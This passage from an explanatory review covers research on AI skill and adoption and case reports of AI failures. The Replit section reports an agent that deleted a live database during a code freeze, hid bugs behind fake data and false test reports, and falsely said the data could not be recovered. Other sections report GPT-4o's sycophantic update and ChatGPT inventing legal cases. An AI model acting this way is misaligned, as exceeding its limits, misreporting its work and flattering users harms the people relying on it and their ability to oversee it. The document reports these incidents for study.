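The researchers think the difference depends on how much the user has to decide. Customers bring their problems to a support worker, who can often send the suggested reply with few changes. A business owner has to choose which problem to work on and then pick a few suggestions out of two dozen.

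A made-up example shows how much skill in choosing suggestions could matter. Suppose each helpful suggestion that an owner follows adds $30 to monthly profit and each unhelpful one costs $15. If five of 20 suggestions are helpful, an owner who picks at random loses an average of $3.75 per suggestion followed, while one who picks a helpful suggestion three times out of four gains $18.75. If a narrower task yields 18 helpful suggestions out of 20, picking at random gains $25.50, and perfect judgment adds only $4.50 more. Experts may gain less than novices on such a task, since they could have done most of it well without help.

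Feedback also differs. A support worker who sends a bad reply often finds out within minutes, when the customer complains. An owner who cuts prices may wait weeks to see the result, and then cannot tell whether the price cut or a slow month caused it.

This explanation is persuasive, but it relies on comparing trials that differ in other ways. Writing experiments usually measure the speed or quality of writing, while the Kenyan trial measured profit, and a better advertisement does not always bring in customers. The two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban do not settle the question, because they disagree about whether beginners gained or lost. A direct test would give some weaker owners the open-ended adviser and others a version that uses their accounts to remove unsuitable suggestions. If the explanation is right, the second group should avoid most of the losses.

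### Knowing less about AI and wanting it more

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, most of which found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked 36 executives at an insurance company which customers they would target with AI products, all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

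One study compared 27 countries. The other six gave people a multiple-choice test of 17 or 25 questions on topics such as how AI works and where companies use it. In one of these, 234 undergraduates rated how they would use a chatbot for four writing assignments, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (handing in its text unchanged). Each extra correct answer on the 25-question test was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, or about half a point for ten more correct answers. The reported statistics imply that test scores account for only about 5% of the variation in the students' ratings.

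Tully and colleagues think that AI seems more magical to people who don't know how it works. In a study of 1,006 US adults, those who scored lower on knowledge of AI agreed more strongly with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and they more often preferred AI to a person for jobs like inventing a recipe. Judging by the published estimates, the sense of magic accounted for roughly 10% to 30% of the link between lower scores and preferring AI. In another study, people with lower scores thought AI was less capable and feared it more, so a belief that AI is better at the work does not seem to explain the preference.

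The last study best supports the explanation. The researchers randomly assigned people to consider either tasks that seem to need human traits, such as writing an opinion article, or related tasks that don't, such as checking a news outlet's sources. People who knew less about AI were keener than others on it for the first kind of task but less keen on it for the second. But the researchers did not assign knowledge at random, so they cannot show that teaching people about AI would make them want it less.

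Their tests also measure neither task skill nor skill with AI. Someone who knows how developers train a model may still write poor instructions for it. A general-knowledge quiz in the third study comes closest to measuring task skill. That study asked 401 online workers how often they had used five kinds of AI tool in the past six months, and people who did worse on the quiz reported more use. But a quiz on history and biology is a poor measure of how well someone does their job.

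Inouzhe Valdes (2026), in *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, reanalysed the data from that third study and separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool, which included image generators and meditation apps. For those four, an increase of one standard deviation in AI knowledge lowered the odds that a person had used a given tool by 32%. For writing assistants, the reduction was 6%, which could easily be due to chance. With the original study's statistical controls, more knowledgeable people used writing assistants significantly less often. The result for writing assistants therefore depends on the choice of controls, unlike the result for the other tools. Because the reanalysis uses the 2025 paper's data, it cannot show whether a new group of people would answer the same way.

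Careless answers could produce a similar pattern. For each of the four less common tools, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used it, so anyone who clicked at random would look like an unusually keen user and would also fail the test. Answers about writing assistants were spread more evenly, so random clicking would distort them less. Carelessness is probably not the whole explanation, because the survey began with an attention check and the link remained after adjusting for the general-knowledge quiz, which careless people would also fail.

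### Developers who use AI more and trust it less

People can also adopt AI without trusting it much. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), a review of the programming website's annual surveys, reports that 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping* reports that the share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI-written code fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025.

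Changes to the survey may explain some of this. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) points out that the 2025 survey replaced a yes-or-no question about use with one about how often. Someone who tried a chatbot once a month might have answered "no" to the old question and "monthly" to the new one. Stack Overflow says it also added a neutral option in 2025. Among people learning to program, the share with at least some trust in AI's accuracy fell from 49% to 37%, but the share with high trust rose from 4% to 6%. The whole fall was among those who trusted it "somewhat", who are the most likely to choose a neutral answer when offered one.

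The survey also reaches different people each year, and they choose whether to respond. Average trust can therefore fall even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 60 developers use AI and 30 of them trust it. The next year, 20 more developers start using it because their employers insist, and only two of them trust it. If the original users' views stay the same, the share of users who trust it falls from 50% to 40%.

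In 2026, 83% of respondents used at least one AI tool, according to Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026). Trust levels in 2025 and 2026 are not comparable because the answer options changed again, although Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) presents trust as having risen enormously. The new options are more informative. The most common answer, chosen by 48%, was that developers trust AI output when they can easily verify it. Only 6.6% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions at work.

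People can check AI output more easily on tasks they are skilled at, so developers may prefer to use AI on familiar work. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% use AI to write code in areas they already know, but only 20% use it to release, run or repair live systems. Mistakes in live systems also do more harm, so familiarity is not the only possible reason for the difference. But the pattern doesn't fit the idea that people mainly use AI for work they cannot do themselves.

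### Four days without language models

Surveys can miss habits that people no longer notice. To reveal these habits, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent users in South Korea to give up language models for four consecutive working days in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher. Whenever they wanted to use a model, they wrote in a diary what they had been about to ask, how they felt and what they would do instead. The researchers collected 200 entries and then interviewed all ten participants.

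Some participants put tasks off until the study was over or dropped them, and others lowered their standards. One graduate student, who always had ChatGPT revise her English messages to her professor, decided the messages didn't have to be perfect. Participants often underestimated how long their work would take without AI, and one English teacher had to rearrange her schedule or work overtime. Several felt awkward about asking other people for help, though two of those who did ask found that help more useful than a model's.

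Participants also reported benefits. They said they understood their work more clearly because they had to follow the reasoning themselves, and they felt that the results belonged to them.

Oh and colleagues argue that the difficulties arise because people have organised their work around instant help, not because they have lost skill. This fits much of what the participants did. Someone who knows that ChatGPT will be back in four days may sensibly leave a tedious job until then, and if someone sends a less polished email, that does not mean they have forgotten how to write a better one.

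But all ten participants said that using language models had held back their skills. The junior developer described himself as "a developer who can't even catch a bug". An undergraduate said that she had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and did not think she could. She never formed that skill, while the developer may have lost his or never had it. The researchers did not test anyone's skills before or after the four days, so they can neither confirm nor rule out that participants lost skill.

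The reported benefits need similar caution. In the diary, Oh and colleagues asked participants every evening to describe any positive changes from working without AI, which may have encouraged them to find some. People can also feel that they understand something better when they don't. The Turkish students who practised with a hint-giving tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. Because Oh and colleagues chose people who already depended on language models, their study cannot show how common these experiences are.

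### Two feedback loops

Skill and adoption may affect each other in a loop. In one version, a person who uses AI practises less, so their skill at the task fades or never develops. Working alone and checking the AI's output both become harder, so the person hands over more work and practises even less.

The evidence for the first step is fairly good for learners. In several experiments, they did worse on their own after practising with AI that gave them answers. The evidence is mixed for experienced workers, as the conflicting colonoscopy studies show. The Kenyan trial suggests that people with less task skill also get worse results from AI, if business performance is a fair measure of that skill.

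The claim that low task skill leads to heavier use has the least support. The undergraduate who could not code without ChatGPT had little wish to learn, because it helped her so well. But owners of weaker Kenyan businesses used the adviser about as much as owners of stronger ones, and developers use AI most on familiar code. Tully and colleagues' results concern knowledge about AI, which a person can lack while being excellent at their job, so they are not evidence for this claim.

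In the other version, users stop relying on the tool when it fails and they cannot work out why. With less practice, they do not learn which tasks suit the tool or how to instruct it. Their next attempt is therefore more likely to fail, and they have even less idea why.

In experiments, people who see an AI system make errors bet less on its answers or bid less to use it, which supports the start of this loop. Dzindolet and colleagues also found that knowing why an aid might fail makes people more willing to rely on it. It is less clear that people give up a tool for good, or that their skill with AI suffers when they do. Developers' use rose while their reported trust fell, which suggests that many keep using AI even when they trust it less, although people who have abandoned AI may be less likely to answer a survey that asks so much about it.

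People must also notice a failure before it can discourage them from using a tool. Some Kenyan owners kept using the adviser even though it was apparently costing them money, and Otis and colleagues could not explain why. The owners may have blamed rivals or the season for their poor sales. If so, people could stay in the first loop when they don't recognise a failure, and enter the second when they recognise one but can't explain it.

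Data from a single point in time cannot show either loop. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026), a working paper on Reddit posts about a ChatGPT outage in December 2024, describes dependence as cyclical. But people who post during an outage are probably among the most affected, and posts about one outage cannot show whether their dependence grew afterwards.

Even a large survey could miss both loops if their effects cancel out. Suppose 30 of 100 people with low task skill come to use AI every day and another 30 give it up in frustration. Average use might barely change, and a researcher could conclude that skill has no effect on adoption. To separate the two groups, researchers would have to follow the same people for a year or more, test both kinds of skill and record how much each person uses AI. They could also explain the cause of each failure to a random half of the users. If people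 quit because they can't diagnose failures, more of that half than of the other should still be using the tool at the end.

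## Case reports of sudden failures

A case report follows one failure from start to finish, which surveys and trials seldom do. It can show what people relied on, what they could see when it failed, how long they took to notice, who explained it and what harm followed, but not how often such failures happen.

### A sudden handover on Air France 447

The most closely studied example comes from aviation, though the automation was not AI. On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigator, reconstructs the last minutes from the flight recorders.

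The crew relied on an autopilot, on automatic engine thrust and on computers that normally prevent a stall, in which the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. At 2:10:05, ice crystals probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The speed readings became incorrect, the autopilot disconnected and the stall protection stopped working. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to take over.

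An alarm immediately signaled to the crew that the autopilot was off, but not why. The flight computers had detected inconsistent speed measurements, yet the screen that lists faults showed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum. The BEA thinks this could have led the crew to believe that flying too fast was the main danger.

The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. A stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. Neither copilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the disconnection and did not recognise the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, although the icing had disrupted the speed readings for about a minute at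 most.

The design of the warning made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured speed was below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings that triggered the warning, so it stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. Lowering the nose, the correct response, made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the copilot reacted by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped.

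A crew that kept the aircraft's attitude and thrust steady could have waited for the speed readings to return. But neither copilot had been trained in flight, at high altitude, to fly by hand or to follow the procedure for unreliable airspeed. When they practised losing the speed readings in the simulator, they did not see the many fault messages that appeared on the real flight. The problem looks more like a skill they never acquired than like deskilling, and having to take over from the automation seems to have made it worse. The BEA also doubted that this crew was unusual. In earlier incidents, nearly every crew that heard the stall warning had considered it irrelevant.

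The full explanation took three years, partly because searchers needed 23 months to recover the flight recorders. The legal dispute took much longer. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter in May 2026, overturning a 2023 acquittal, and fined each the maximum of €225,000. According to Airways, the court held that the companies could have prevented the crash by dealing sooner with known icing and training risks. Air France had modified the probes on the first of its aircraft two days before the accident. Al Jazeera's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026) reports that Airbus plans to appeal.

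### Invented cases in court filings

The copilots knew immediately that something was wrong. A lawyer who files an invented citation may not know until an opponent looks it up.

*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin, describes the best-known example, *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers for a man suing an airline over an injury used ChatGPT for legal research because their subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with invented quotations and plausible names such as *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the man's lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

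In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them both for the original mistake and for defending the fake cases after the challenge, so they would probably have received a lighter penalty if they had admitted the mistake promptly.

This kind of error is still common three years later. Charlotin had identified 1,455 cases by 17 May 2026. By 10 October the database listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, an AI vendor. That is an increase of about five a day, but some of the added cases may be older decisions found later, so courts may not have issued new decisions at that rate.

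The database mostly includes decisions in which a court found, or implied, that someone had relied on invented material. It leaves out mere allegations and fake citations that nobody noticed. It also cannot show whether the problem is becoming more common per AI-assisted filing, because nobody knows how many such filings there are.

Many of the people caught were representing themselves, and a passage quoted on Willison's blog attributes most of the US cases to such people. In one early lawsuit in Maine, the database lists two invented cases in a self-represented person's filing. The court dismissed the complaint and ordered payment of legal fees and costs. A lawyer can usually check whether a case exists by searching a legal database. Someone without a lawyer may not have access to such a database, and may be using a chatbot for that reason.

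Searching for a case's name does not catch every error. The *Mata* entry also lists seven misrepresentations of case law. Finding one requires reading and understanding the decision, which takes more time and skill than searching for a name.

### A ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic, so that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The new version also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Even people who noticed the change found it harder to judge because personal advice can't be looked up in a database.

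OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later conceded that it had said too little in its release notes.

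OpenAI had tested the update and its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it required before a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it.

Users' ratings may also have helped cause the fault. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on whether people gave answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. It thinks this and other changes, each of which had looked useful alone, together weakened the part of the training that had kept flattery in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings are a poor test of whether the advice is good.

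A user could easily notice the gushing tone but might not notice the bad advice. If someone asked on 26 April whether to leave their job and start a business, an enthusiastic answer might have reflected the plan's merits or the faulty update. A person who knew the trade could have judged the plan independently, but people often ask for advice because they lack that knowledge.

OpenAI published a short account within days and a detailed one on 2 May, eight days after the release began. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, criticised the short one as "relatively thin" but welcomed the detailed one, comparing it to a good outage report. The short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, gave a figure of 500 million weekly ChatGPT users, but neither account includes an estimate of how many acted on bad advice. Users could at least use the dates to reconsider what ChatGPT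 had told them that weekend.

### Three overlapping faults in Claude

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude complained that its answers had got worse. They were right, but the company took weeks to find out why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

One bug sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers increased the number of misdirected requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their follow-up questions were likely to go there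 too. Some people therefore had a run of bad answers while others had none, and their reports contradicted each other.

Another bug, introduced on 25 August, sometimes caused errors that a reader could spot, such as Thai or Chinese characters in English answers or obvious mistakes in computer code. The last bug could make the software discard the most likely next piece of text. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden this problem until engineers removed it, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The same request might then succeed once and fail the next time, and the bug behaved differently depending on whether debugging tools were switched on.

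At first, Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change.

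*Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025) quotes a notice to users from around 9 September, which described the Sonnet 4 fault as affecting "a small percentage" of requests from 5 August to 4 September, with a greater impact in the last week. Anthropic gave the figures of 16% and 30% in its full account, which its status page linked to on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. A programmer deciding whether to recheck a month of work might choose differently after reading "30% of Claude Code users" than after reading "a small percentage".

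Without an explanation, users have to guess at a motive. Anthropic felt it necessary to state that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Willison, in *Anthropic*, welcomed the detail but thought the company's reputation for reliable service had suffered. The amount of bad code or advice the bugs produced is unknown.

### A deleted database and a false report about recovery

An AI agent can do harm before anyone acts on its answers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts the episode from Lemkin's posts. He had built a prototype within hours, spent over $600 beyond his monthly subscription in a few days, and called Replit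 the most addictive app he had used since childhood.

On 18 July, Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody is supposed to change the software. He also complained that the agent had been hiding bugs behind fake data and false test reports. At one point it filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Lemkin said he had told it eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this.

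Lemkin could easily tell that something had gone badly wrong because the database was missing. The fake data and false reports were silent errors until he looked more closely. When he asked about recovery, the agent told him that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database and that every earlier version was gone. But the rollback worked, and he had his data back by the next day. A rollback includes "any database changes", according to a description of the feature quoted by The Stack.

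The agent also wrote that the deletion was a catastrophic error of judgement. This apparent explanation was no more reliable than the statement about recovery, because a language model can produce a fluent confession without any record of what caused the failure.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Fortune (2025) reported on 23 July that the company had begun automatically separating customers' live databases from their development databases. The company was also improving rollbacks and adding a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. Masad confirmed the deletion, but most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots.

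Lemkin went back to using Replit on 19 July, with less enthusiasm. The next day, he reported that the agent had broken another code freeze within seconds. His trust had fallen sharply, but he kept relying on the tool for a while.

### Who could have caught each failure

| Case | First sign for the user | Who explained it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air France 447 | An alarm, at once | Official investigators, after three years | 228 deaths |
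| *Mata v. Avianca* | None before opponents objected | The judge, in June 2023 | A $5,000 fine and damaged credibility |
| GPT-4o update | Excessive flattery | OpenAI, in full after eight days | Unknown |
| Claude faults | Odd characters, or just worse answers | Anthropic, in full after six weeks | Unknown |
| Replit deletion | A missing database | Replit's chief executive, in part, within five days | Lost time and a scare |

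The lawyers in *Mata* had the skill to catch their error and needed only access to a proper legal database. The pilots' case is less clear. A properly trained crew could have kept the aircraft flying, but the BEA concluded that airline training at the time did not reliably teach the necessary skills. Blaming individuals would therefore miss much of the problem.

Lemkin could not enforce a code freeze by typing instructions. An experienced developer might have limited the damage by keeping the live database where the agent could not reach it, but Replit advertised its service to people with no coding skills, who were the least likely to know to do this. Replit could protect all of them by making this separation automatic.

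Only the providers could find the causes of the two behaviour changes, but skilled users could still reject bad answers and report problems. Anthropic said that reports of specific changes and examples of odd behaviour had helped it isolate the bugs. A programmer who saves a few standard requests with their correct answers could send more useful reports than one who only feels that the tool has got worse.

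In both *Mata* and the Replit deletion, people made the mistake of asking the system that had failed about its failure and believing the answer. The lawyers asked ChatGPT for copies of cases it had invented, and Lemkin at first accepted the agent's account of the rollback. A legal database or Replit's documentation would have been a better source, because a fault in the model would not affect either.

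The value of a prompt explanation depends on how long users have to act on it. The pilots of Flight 447 had less than a minute before the sustained stall warning began. A message that the airspeed readings were unreliable could have pointed them to the right procedure, but the report came three years later and could help only other crews. Users of Claude could have rechecked their work or switched to another model in August if Anthropic had known about the fault then. OpenAI's users probably gained more from the quick withdrawal of the update than from the explanation, because OpenAI restored the old version before most of the details came out.

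These judgments are partly guesswork, because nobody can rerun the failures with an earlier explanation and compare the results. Researchers can make that comparison in experiments, but they have found that an explanation can restore trust in an unreliable system.

### Counting reported incidents

Collecting many cases makes up for some of the weaknesses of a single one. Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They used three language models, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify whether each entry involved overreliance, based only on its title and description. The instructions excluded simple AI errors and deliberate misuse, such as voice-cloning scams. Ibrahim and colleagues counted only the 147 entries (11%) that all three models classified as overreliance. The number of these cases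 had grown as AI use spread.

To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 entries without seeing the models' answers and agreed with the models on 78. The published scores imply that the researcher and the models each found 37 cases of overreliance, but only 26 of these matched. That conflicts with the paper's description of the sample, which says the models had labelled half of the entries as overreliance. If the same error rates held for the whole database, about 103 of the 147 entries the models labelled as overreliance would be genuine, and the models would have missed about 208 others, so the true share would be closer to 23% than 11%. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels good enough for describing trends but not for stronger claims about numbers.

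Even perfect labels would not give a rate of harm. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = uses × harm per use × share of harms reported

If use grows fourfold while the harm per use halves, the number of reports doubles even though each use is safer. Reports can also rise with no change in harm if journalists become more interested in AI. The 11% is a share of reported incidents, so it does not mean that people over-rely on AI in 11% of uses.

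Reporting is also very uneven. A plane crash, a deleted database or a lawyer's public humiliation attracts attention, as did the simultaneous failure of three chatbots one morning in September 2026, but a wrong profit figure in an internal memo does not, even if it costs the company money. Silent errors are the least likely to appear in any collection, because somebody has to discover them first. The best-documented cases are therefore unusually dramatic, and most come from companies or courts that chose or had to publish the details.

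Entries can also be inaccurate. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page states that the Replit deletion reportedly caused "significant data loss", but Lemkin recovered the database. A researcher who added up harms from such summaries would count this temporary loss.

To estimate an error rate, researchers would need to check a random sample of uses, whether or not anyone had complained. Looking only at failures that end badly can make a danger seem smaller or larger than it is. Before Flight 447, other crews had lost their speed readings in cruise without straying far from their flight paths. Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew of these events and thought the risk was under control because a procedure existed for it. The BEA found that they had overlooked how often crews failed to use the procedure.
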